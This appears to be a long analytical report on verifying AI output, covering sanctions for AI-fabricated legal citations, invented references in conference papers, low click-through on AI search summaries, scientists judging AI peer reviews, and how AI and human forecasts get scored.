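All three errors appeared in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, which the California Court of Appeal decided in September 2025. The plaintiff's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his appeal briefs. Mixon, the court's managing attorney, writes in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer then ran the opening brief through Claude, Gemini and Grok to catch mistakes, but that the four systems amplified each other's fabrications. TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, quotes a passage of the opinion in which the court concluded that the lawyer had filed the briefs without reading the cases he cited.

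The opposing lawyers could also have checked the quotations, and had good reason to, since finding an invented one would have helped their case. But they never alerted the court, and seem to have learned of the problem only when it ordered the plaintiff's lawyer to explain himself, according to the court's opinion as quoted in WisBlawg (2025), a law library blog. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* reports that the court found the fabrications itself. Of the 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief, 21 were fake.

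The court also wrote that many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics for which the lawyer had cited them, and that a few did not exist (quoted in SoCal Appellate, 2025). So someone who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed most of the errors. Searching each case for the quoted words would have exposed the fake quotations. Checking all 23 quotations at five minutes each would have taken just under two hours.

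The lawyer said he hadn't known that AI could invent legal sources. The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers have a fundamental duty to read what they cite. It considered the appeal frivolous but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, noting that the opposing lawyers had not reported the fakes. In a New York case in October 2026, by contrast, a federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Decisions like these give lawyers a financial reason to look up their opponents' citations.

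### Two signatures on every brief

In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides cited cases that didn't exist. Each side had a lawyer from outside Mississippi and a local lawyer who sponsored the other's admission to the court. The out-of-state lawyers drafted the briefs, according to Reason's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides*. The invented cases were in three documents from late 2025, according to FindLaw, when the city asked the judge to decide the dispute without a trial and Withers's lawyers opposed the request. Both lawyers for the filing side signed each document.

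The court's order, which Law360 Canada reproduces, lists the citations. One of them is "84 So. 3d 35", which means page 35 of volume 84 in the third series of the *Southern Reporter*, a published collection of court decisions. To check it, a lawyer only has to turn to that page or type the reference into a legal database. The drafter and the local lawyer could have done this before signing, and the two opposing lawyers could have done it when they received the brief.

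On 10 December 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock ordered the lawyers on both sides to explain why she should not punish them. On 8 June 2026 she removed all four from the case and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from her district's courts for two years. She wrote that their "practice of blindly relying on technology" had produced the invented citations, as quoted by Steptoe. She also warned of the risk of "serving as a rubber-stamp", according to 404 Media.

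Like an approval on a pull request, a lawyer's signature on a brief makes the signer responsible for the document without showing that they read it. Sometimes the signer has almost no time to read it. In a Delaware case from November 2026, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute, though he still took responsibility for its errors.

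### More than 2,000 court cases

The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca*, from 2023. Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT for research in a suit against an airline and cited at least six court decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, Mata's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, said he had been naive to hope the case would teach other lawyers to be careful.

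The account of *Mata* comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of court decisions about content invented by AI. The database had 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*, and 212 on 16 July 2025, according to a mailing-list post by Jones (2025), also titled *AI Hallucination Cases*. By 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. On 10 October 2026, the latest date for which Vaquill gives a count, it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States. The database grew by about four cases a day between July 2025 and May 2026, and about five a day after that.

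With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out fake citations that nobody looked up and those that a careful lawyer removed before filing. The number of cases depends on how many people use AI to prepare filings, how often the AI makes mistakes, and how often somebody notices and a judge writes about it. The database also includes people who represented themselves, so it doesn't measure only how careful lawyers are.

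The number of court filings with fabricated material has kept rising, even as some of the penalties have become much heavier. Steptoe reports that in June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended two immigration lawyers after briefs in their case cited nonexistent cases and made-up quotations. The lawyers had defended these as typing errors. Another appeals court sanctioned two Tennessee lawyers that year for misconduct that included more than 24 fake citations, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. In September, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer over a murder appeal in which ChatGPT had made up police testimony (*New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, The Jerusalem Post).

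But sanctions may still have made people more careful. If AI-assisted filings grew tenfold while cases on the list grew fivefold, the rate per filing would have halved, even though the list was growing faster than ever. Nobody has published the number of AI-assisted filings, so we can't tell whether this has happened.

Switching to specialist software doesn't solve the problem for lawyers. Some legal research tools retrieve real documents before they answer, but a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. If a lawyer used ten answers from a tool with a 17% rate, and the errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Newer tools may do better, but the rate would have to be far lower before a lawyer could safely file ten answers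 unchecked.

### Invented references in published papers

Scientific papers get more formal scrutiny than most legal briefs, and the reviewers are experts in the subject. Staff of the AI-detection company GPTZero report that they scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed at least 100 invented citations (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*). These were in 51 papers, about 1.1% of those scanned, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. (Fortune (2026) reports 53 papers.) At least three reviewers had assessed each paper before it was accepted.

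GPTZero used its own product, Hallucination Check, so it benefits from finding many errors. But readers don't have to trust the company, because they can look up the references themselves.

A separate audit, *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026), found an even larger problem. The researchers built a program that looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. About one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, and at a major computer security conference that year, contained at least two references that were probably hallucinated. They counted references to papers that didn't exist and references that gave a real paper a substantially wrong list of authors, but not ordinary slips such as a wrong year or a slightly different spelling of a name.

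Usually fewer than 1% of references had these faults, but a large conference publishes many references. For example, 5,000 papers with 50 references each would have 250,000 references. If 0.2% of them were invented, that would be 500 invented references.

One scan of a whole conference cost about four cents per paper. At that price, scanning all 5,290 papers NeurIPS accepted in 2025 would cost around $212. This is evidence that people skip checks they could easily afford.

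Checking references takes somewhat more than running a program, because a person has to confirm what the program finds. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) audited papers on computing education and found that most suspicious references were ordinary mistakes, legitimate variants or database errors. After checking by hand, the researchers confirmed 30 invented references in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At one 2026 conference, 2.3% of papers had at least one invented reference.

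The problem seems to be recent. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at six language technology conferences, but only two at one of the field's major conferences in 2024. Authors made mistakes in their references long before AI, so the audits try to separate invented sources from ordinary errors.

These studies mostly examined papers that had already passed review. They counted the invented references that reviewers missed but not the ones they caught, so they can't give a detection rate. Reviewers may also see references as the authors' responsibility, much as mathematicians hold the author mainly responsible for a proof. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) cites an analysis of papers still under review for another AI conference, which found more than 50 hallucinations. Some reviewers had given the affected papers 8 out of 10.

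Readers can't follow an invented reference to the evidence, and the author can't have read the source. The paper's results may still be right, since the reference may support only a passing remark in the introduction. A paper can also cite a real source for something that isn't in it. The program that Russinovich and colleagues built would not detect such errors, and in *Noland* they far outnumbered the invented cases.

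### Readers who don't follow the links

Many AI answers now include links that let readers compare the answer with its sources. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025), the Pew Research Center analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a link in the AI summary on 1% of visits to search results pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

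The second comparison doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking, because Google shows summaries for some kinds of search more than others. Someone who types the name of their bank probably wants to visit its website, while someone who asks how long to boil an egg may only want a number.

Ouyang and Narechania asked students to judge AI answers, and even these students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. This figure isn't directly comparable with Pew's, which is a share of page visits.

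People who don't click on a source may still have checked the claim. They may already know the answer, compare the summary with other results on the same page without opening any, run a second search, or ask a colleague. Some answers also matter too little to be worth checking. And some people who do click only want to read more, and never compare the source with the claim.

So the 1% is an upper limit on how often people checked summaries through the links, not an estimate of the checking rate. Even if every click was a careful check, people used the links to check only about one summary in a hundred.

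### Scientists who judged AI reviews

Looking up a technical claim about a paper often takes longer than looking up a citation, because someone has to find the relevant passage, table or piece of code. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026), scientists judged many such claims. The study mainly compared AI and human reviewers, but the scientists' comments also show how some of them checked the claims.

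The researchers took 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, mostly *Nature Communications*. They used the versions from before peer review and the reviews that the journals later published. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro then reviewed the same versions. The three models, all older than the best now available, could search the web and open any supplementary files and code that came with the paper. Each wrote up to five criticisms per paper.

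Forty-five scientists with expertise in the papers' subjects spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms. They decided whether each criticism was correct. If it was, they rated its significance and, unless they rated it insignificant, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Rated correct, significant and well supported |
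|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 did better than the best human reviewer on the combined measure. The other two models also scored higher, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. About a quarter of the AI criticisms didn't appear in any human review, and most of those were correct. But all three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, so an author or editor who accepted every AI criticism would often be misled.

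The comparison may favor the AI reviewers. The researchers told them to raise at most five problems, all significant, while the human reviewers were free to mention small ones and made nearly nine points each on average. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, which could have raised or lowered their ratings.

The scientists' ratings are also a check, but not a perfectly reliable one. On 27 of the papers, two scientists rated the same criticisms, and they agreed 85.8% of the time about whether a criticism was correct. That is not far above chance. Because the scientists rated almost nine in ten criticisms correct, two people rating at random in those proportions would agree about 80% of the time. Kim and colleagues prefer a statistic that is less sensitive to this imbalance, and by that measure the agreement was almost perfect.

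Some incorrect criticisms were easy to disprove. In 37 comments, scientists objected that an AI reviewer had overlooked or misunderstood something the paper already addressed. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias in climate models. The scientist who judged this criticism replied that the correction was in lines 489 to 496.

Criticisms of the code took more work to check. About three quarters of the papers came with code, and half of all papers had 18 or more code files. Some scientists examined the code closely. One confirmed Gemini's claim that a program was using information from its test data during training, and found another bug in the process. On a different paper, two scientists checked a claim that data files were missing. One found the files in the download, while the other found only empty files there but located the real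 ones on GitHub.

Other scientists judged Gemini's criticisms without fully checking the code. One wrote, "I didn't examine their code, but it looks like it wasn't a fair comparison." Another rated a criticism incorrect without running the code, assuming that the authors had not made the mistake Gemini described, but admitted that the mistake would be significant if real. A third thought Gemini seemed to be right, but had not read all of the code and so couldn't rule out that a supposedly missing step was elsewhere in it.

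One scientist used AI to check four claims about a single paper's code. One of the claims came from Claude Opus 4.5, and the scientist checked it with Claude Code, a programming tool that runs on models from the same family. This may work well, since an AI system can read a lot of code quickly and run it. But related models could also make the same mistake, as the lawyer in *Noland* learned when he relied on several AI systems to check a brief.

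The comments can't show how many scientists checked the code, because the comment box was optional. Someone who wrote nothing may have spent an hour in the code or never opened it. But a few scientists described their normal habits as reviewers. One said they did not regularly look at code because it would take too much time, and another said they checked it only when very suspicious of the results.

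The most serious problem an AI reviewer found in code was in a paper on a wireless health-monitoring patch. The paper described a sensor that took up to 800 measurements a second, but Gemini pointed out that the program paused for half a second on each cycle, which would allow only about two. No other reviewer, human or AI, noticed this. The scientist who judged the criticism wrote that a human reviewer "would not open up the raw code to find this out", and that if the code was right, the paper's core data were wrong.

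## Forecasts that nobody scores

A lawyer can look up a citation before filing a brief, but nobody can score a forecast until the outcome is known, and by then people may have acted on the forecast. Scoring therefore usually comes too late to prevent a mistake and is mainly useful for deciding how far to trust the same forecaster next time.

### What scoring requires

To score a forecast, people need:

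- a question with a clear answer
- a date by which to answer it
- a stated probability
- a record of the forecast
- someone who returns to it after the date.

Suppose a funder writes that a charity "will probably expand in Europe", and two years later the charity has one part-time employee in Belgium. The funder can call that expansion, and a critic can disagree. If the charity had hired nobody, the funder could say that it might still expand, because the forecast had no date. "Probably" could also mean anything from 55% to 90%.

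Staff at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, made a similar forecast that somebody could score. They gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff working in at least two European countries apart from the UK by 1 January 2018 (Prieto, 2022, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*). Anyone who knows where the grantee's staff were working by then can score this forecast in a minute. The author of the vague version never decided what would count as being wrong, so nobody can score it.

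A forecast can include a probability and a date and still be partly vague. Another prediction on Prieto's list gave a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years. Scoring it depends on the expert's standards and on someone remembering to ask the expert.

The problem is worse for forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to study how accurate such forecasts had been, but found that many were too imprecise to judge. Even when a forecast was precise, it could be hard to find out what had happened.

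### The Brier score

The usual measure for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so 0.25 is a natural baseline for someone who knows nothing about the event.

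A single score is weak evidence about a forecaster. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to events that really do have an 80% chance. One time in five the event won't happen, and she will score worse than someone who just said 50%. Over a series of independent forecasts, this becomes much less likely:

| Number of 80% forecasts | Chance that her average is worse than 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 10 | 12% |
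| 20 | 3% |
| 50 | 0.6% |

The average depends on two abilities, calibration and resolution. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Resolution is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

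### Grants, government projects and commentators

People made the forecasts in the counts that follow, so these are a human baseline.

Open Philanthropy's staff can add predictions to the write-up in which they recommend a grant. The organisation copies these into a database and later asks the same staff to mark them true or false. By 16 March 2022 it had 2,850 predictions, and Open Philanthropy published what had become of them:

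| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Not yet due | 1,448 |
| No end date | 57 |
| Due, marked true or false | 743 |
| Due, marked "not assessed" | 115 |
| Due, not yet marked | 487 |
| All | 2,850 |

Staff had marked 55% of the 1,345 predictions that were due as true or false. This rate is probably higher than in most workplaces, because the organisation has a standard form and a database for predictions and asks staff to go back and score them. The rate was also likely to rise, because staff wait to score many predictions until a grant comes up for renewal. Some of the "not assessed" predictions were impossible to score, for example because the grant never happened, and others were too vague or would have taken too long to look into. The count excludes expectations about grants that staff didn't write down.

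The average score was 0.217, somewhat better than 0.25. Prieto attributes this mostly to good calibration. The Brier score equals miscalibration minus resolution plus the uncertainty of the events, which was about 0.25 here. Resolution was 0.037, which leaves only about 0.004 for miscalibration. Staff made most of the forecasts in seconds or minutes, which may be why they weren't better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Without the scoring, nobody would have known that only five of the eight predictions made with more than 90% confidence came true. This was the one clear weakness in calibration, though eight is a small sample.

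Governments make much larger forecasts. A department that asks for money to build a railway has to predict what the railway will achieve, and an evaluation checks whether it did. The UK National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021) reported that in 2019 only £35 billion of the £432 billion for major projects, or 8%, had robust evaluation plans. Another 64% had no evaluation arrangements, according to a parliamentary committee cited by The Independent.

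In its *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025), the Evaluation Task Force, a government unit, looked again at 227 major projects with a total cost of £834 billion. It found that 63% had some form of evaluation plan and 34% had a good one. The good plans covered 45% of the cost. The share was 68% for infrastructure and construction but 2% for military projects, whose results are harder to define and measure. Only 17% of all projects had a good plan for working out whether the benefits had been worth the money.

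The rise from 8% to 45% of spending overstates the improvement, because the second review accepted a type of evaluation that the first did not. Both reviews also counted evaluation plans, and a project may never carry out even an excellent plan. The 2025 figures include evaluations that had barely begun. Some project teams had left too little time to design an evaluation early on, which made the project's effects hard to estimate later, just as the funder's vague forecast was hard to check.

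Every major project must now be evaluated, and the teams must publish their evaluation plans. By May 2026 there were 213 projects, costing £996.3 billion, according to the Evaluation Task Force's *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). The next full review is due by March 2028, so how many teams comply won't be clear for a while.

Public commentators seldom have a system for recording and scoring their forecasts. One exception is the State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous year's. It has graded 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be poor for events the forecasters thought nearly certain and very good for long shots. The forecasters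 also chose only predictions they could grade, so the record can't show how much ordinary commentary is precise enough to score.

### How benchmarks score AI forecasters

People can score AI forecasts much more thoroughly than this. Benchmarks for AI forecasters use events whose outcomes nobody knows yet, so that a system can't have learned the answer in training or find it online.

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has two kinds of question. "Dataset" questions come automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market" questions come from websites where people bet on or forecast events. According to Epoch AI, a program collects new questions and outcomes every night and scores the forecasts with a version of the Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. The adjustment matters because competitors answer different questions. The institute's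 *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that the newest AI models share no questions with the original group of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. According to the institute, the main weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The institute has to estimate how they would do on today's questions, and the estimate gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

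Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this weakness, comparing the benchmark to a race in which the humans left the track two years ago. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) points out that forecasters answering market questions are given the current market price, which is already a good forecast. By 11 August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Among those with enough market questions to judge, 442 had done worse than they would have by copying the price, and none had clearly beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 forecasters would pass a 5% significance test by luck alone. The superforecasters didn't clearly beat the price either, so a tie between them and an AI system on these questions may be weak evidence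 of how well either would do without a market price.

The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by running a new contest each season. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. Metaculus chose ten bots to compare with the professionals based on their results on the other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't affect the choice. Metaculus scored 297 of the tournament's 327 questions, or 91%.

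Metaculus then compared the combined forecasts of the two teams, using its own scoring rule rather than the Brier score. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, notes that the last difference is far too small to show that the professionals were really ahead. But the top four individual forecasters were all people.

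By late 2026 the best AI systems forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions of this kind, and we know this because somebody scored nearly every answer.

### Predictions inside ordinary advice

Most people get AI predictions in answers to everyday questions. For example, someone asks a chatbot whether to replace an old boiler with a heat pump, and it answers that the pump should pay for itself in about eight years. This forecast has a date but no probability, and although it may stay in the person's chat history, nobody has made a note to check it later. ForecastBench and Metaculus don't count such predictions, so we can't use their results to estimate how often people check them. The rate is probably very low, since even an organisation with a scoring system had dealt with only 55% of its due forecasts.

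Even if the owner went back to the prediction, they couldn't tell whether the pump had paid for itself without knowing what the old boiler would have cost over the same eight years. Advice is mostly about how one choice will turn out compared with another, and people see only the outcome of the choice they make.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) explains why AI advice is harder to test than ordinary forecasts. A question about what will happen *if* a party wins an election has no answer unless the party wins. Even then, the result doesn't show what the win caused, because voters may have chosen the party in response to an economy that was already failing. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Its researchers are now using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they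 can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. Every forecast then has a definite answer, but it isn't yet known how far skill at the game carries over to boilers or elections.

A good benchmark record is still some reason to trust a forecast that nobody will score, just as a doctor's exam results are some reason to trust a diagnosis. But the record has to come from a similar system answering similar questions. The top benchmark entries are mostly specialised systems, and Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

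Skill may not carry over between subjects either. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of events. He concludes that superforecasters, who have the best records on world affairs, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Alexander mentions a forecast from the summer of 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one, so the forecast scores 0.9025, close to the worst possible. One such miss could be bad luck, but a long run of misses in the same direction is hard to explain as luck.

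### A scenario that its authors graded

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025 with many checkable predictions. People wrote the scenario, so it is also part of the baseline. In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. The overall grade was about 0.65, where 1 means that events kept pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

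Some individual results were clear. In the scenario, AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, up from 72%, so AI had made about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall grade depended on how the graders combined the results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 0.75, and the median is 0.84. The graders reasonably averaged within categories first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, and got a lower figure, between 0.58 and 0.66.

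In another case, they had to decide which forecast to grade because their published graph predicting how quickly AI would become able to complete longer coding tasks contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times the pace shown on that graph, but 1.04 times the pace in a central version of their model. A record of a forecast is useful for scoring only if it shows what the forecaster meant.

The authors graded their verbal predictions more leniently. They judged most of them to be on pace, including one that companies would "frequently" update their models. A reader commented that they had never defined "frequently", and that he had taken it to mean daily or weekly training on the latest news. The text fits both his reading and theirs. The authors also acknowledged that one of their correct predictions had already been true when they published it.

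Grades can also change. In February the authors thought that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, to calculate that this speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. METR's rough estimate was that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Someone who had read only the February grading would have had the wrong idea of how that prediction turned out.

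### Which forecasts get scored

Forecasters who publish only some of their scores may mislead readers even if every score is correct. Suppose someone makes 100 forecasts at 70%, and 70 come true. Her average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. If she scores all 70 successes but only half of the 30 failures, her average falls to 0.16. She also seems underconfident, because 82% of her scored forecasts came true.

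This can happen even if she is honest. A forecast that something will happen by a certain date can come true early, but it can't fail until the date has passed. Imagine 50 forecasts, each giving an even chance that something will happen within five years. If 25 of the events happen, at a steady rate, then after two years ten forecasts have come true and none has failed. A forecast with no end date can never fail, which is why Open Philanthropy's staff were adding dates to the 57 that lacked them.

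Scoring Open Philanthropy's 487 overdue predictions could have changed its results. Many belonged to active grants that might be renewed, which may differ from grants that had ended. If the overdue predictions had averaged 0.30, they would have raised the overall score from 0.217 to 0.25, no better than always saying 50%. Nothing suggests they were that bad, but the published score doesn't rule it out. The person who made a prediction usually also scored it, and could have scored it too generously without noticing.

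Forecasters also choose what to predict. Open Philanthropy's long-range forecasts were about as accurate as its short-range ones, which is surprising if the distant future is harder to predict. Prieto suggests that staff may have made long-range forecasts only about things that seemed predictable. If so, the record accurately reflects how well they did on those forecasts but is a poor guide to how well they would do on harder ones.

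Forecasts on questions that settle quickly get scored first. A system can enter ForecastBench's preliminary ranking about ten days after submitting forecasts, and its main ranking after 50 days. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on the preliminary ranking. By April, after more questions had settled, only one was, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute still considers the preliminary scores fairly stable, and by July the preliminary ranking had 17 entries above the superforecasters.

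For some subjects, the wait is far longer. In 2022 the institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts, about long-term dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025 it could score 38 near-term questions, on which the two groups did about equally well (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). But people who predict the next three years equally well can still disagree badly about the rest of the century, and the longer forecasts matter most for preventing a catastrophe.

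A forecaster can make a partial record much less misleading by publishing the number of forecasts that were due but went unscored, as Open Philanthropy did. Benchmarks go further, because the organisers fix the questions in advance and a program scores all of them. AI could help score ordinary forecasts more completely. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisited ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and left much of the scoring to two AI models. An assistant could do the same for every dated prediction in a person's files, or in its own past advice, though it would have to skip those that state only that something will probably happen.

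## Why checks are skipped or fail, compared across the cases

People skipped checks or missed errors in all six cases, but not always for the same reasons. The table gives the best available figures. The figures for human-written code, published proofs and forecasts are baselines, because people rather than AI produced that work.

| Case | The check | What it costs | Checking rate | Detection rate | Who loses if an error gets through |
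|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written code | A colleague reads the change | Minutes to hours | 31% to about 86% of pull requests | 3% to 65%, depending on the flaw | The software's users |
| Code by AI agents | A person reads the change, or a program tests it | Minutes to hours for a person, very little for a program | 16% to roughly 86% of pull requests | Not measured | The software's users |
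| Published proofs | A referee reads the paper | Eight to ten hours on average | Not measured | Not measured | Researchers who build on the result |
| Proofs by AI | Specialists read the proof, or Lean checks it | Two or three specialists per proof, or computer time plus reading the statement | Not measured | Not measured for referees, close to 100% of invalid steps for Lean | Researchers who build on the result |
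| Citations | Somebody looks up the source | Minutes, or four cents a paper for a program | Not measured for briefs and papers, at most 1% through the links in search summaries | Not measured | Clients, courts and readers, and sometimes the author |
| Forecasts | Somebody compares the forecast with the outcome | About a minute for a clear question, after the wait | 55% of due forecasts at one organisation | Not measured | Whoever acted on the forecast |

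The checking rates should not be ranked because they measure different things. For example, the 1% is a share of page visits, while the 55% is a share of forecasts. The measured detection rates cover only four flaws in short pieces of code. The entry for Lean is inferred from how its kernel works rather than measured.

Even the two rows about code are uncertain. The low figures come from Duma and colleagues, who included pull requests that nobody merged. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers merged pull requests from a different collection. In that collection, the share of agents' changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the usual level for human-written changes.

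Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if the developer who asked for the change counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, that developer was the only person who examined the change. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%.

### Cost

The simplest explanation for a skipped check is that checking costs too much. Catalini and colleagues base their model on this idea, using two costs that change at different rates.

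They first arrange tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost of having an agent do task *i* is

c_A(i) = i/K_C

where K_C stands for computing power and the knowledge an agent can draw on. Firms use an agent when this cost is below the wage, w. Agents therefore do a share wK_C of all tasks, until they do everything. If K_C doubles, so does that share.

The cost of verifying task *i* is

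c_H(i) = w × t(i)/S

Here t(i) is the time until the true result is known, which may be milliseconds for code that won't compile or years for an investment. S is the verifier's experience, which lets them recognise a bad result sooner. Waiting counts as a cost even if the verifier does nothing, because somebody is liable for the outcome until it is known. The formula doesn't include computing power, so more of it makes agents cheaper but not verification.

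People verify a task only if the cost is below their budget, B, which means that t(i) must be less than BS/w. Suppose that w is $50 an hour, S is 5 and B is $20. People can then afford to verify anything whose result becomes apparent within two hours. Suppose also that 40% of tasks meet this condition, whether or not they are easy to automate, and that agents start with half of all tasks. If computing power doubles, the model's four zones change like this:

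| Zone | Share of tasks before | Share of tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial (agents do it, people can afford to verify it) | 20% | 40% |
| Runaway risk (agents do it, people can't afford to verify it) | 30% | 60% |
| Human artisan (people do it, and can afford to verify it) | 20% | 0% |
| Pure tacit (people do it, and can't afford to verify it) | 30% | 0% |

The amount of agents' work that people lack the resources to verify has doubled, although verification is no harder than before. The share that people can verify is still 40%, and it would fall only if agents took on tasks that were harder to verify or if people became worse at verifying.

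Catalini and colleagues expect people to become worse, because they gain experience from the routine work that agents are taking over. In the model, experience changes at the rate

dS/dt = T_m + T_sim − δS

T_m is the time people spend on routine work, T_sim is the time they spend on deliberate practice, and δ is the rate at which experience fades. Experience settles at (T_m + T_sim)/δ, where gains and losses balance. If people did no deliberate practice and agents did half of their routine work, their experience would eventually halve, and the longest acceptable wait would then fall from two hours to one.

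Hiring better experts might not help, because their wages could rise faster than their speed. For a verifier with twice the original experience who charged $120 an hour, the limit would be one hour and 40 minutes.

In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, Murray mentions research that found employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%. This fits the prediction that people will get less practice, but it doesn't show that anyone has become worse at finding errors.

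Checks on proofs are probably skipped or fail in large part because few people can referee them and each proof takes hours or weeks. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to confirm.

But effort can't fully explain why people skip checks, because they also skip easy ones, such as looking up the quotations in the *Noland* brief or scanning the NeurIPS papers for invented references. Both of these checks fall in the model's safe zone.

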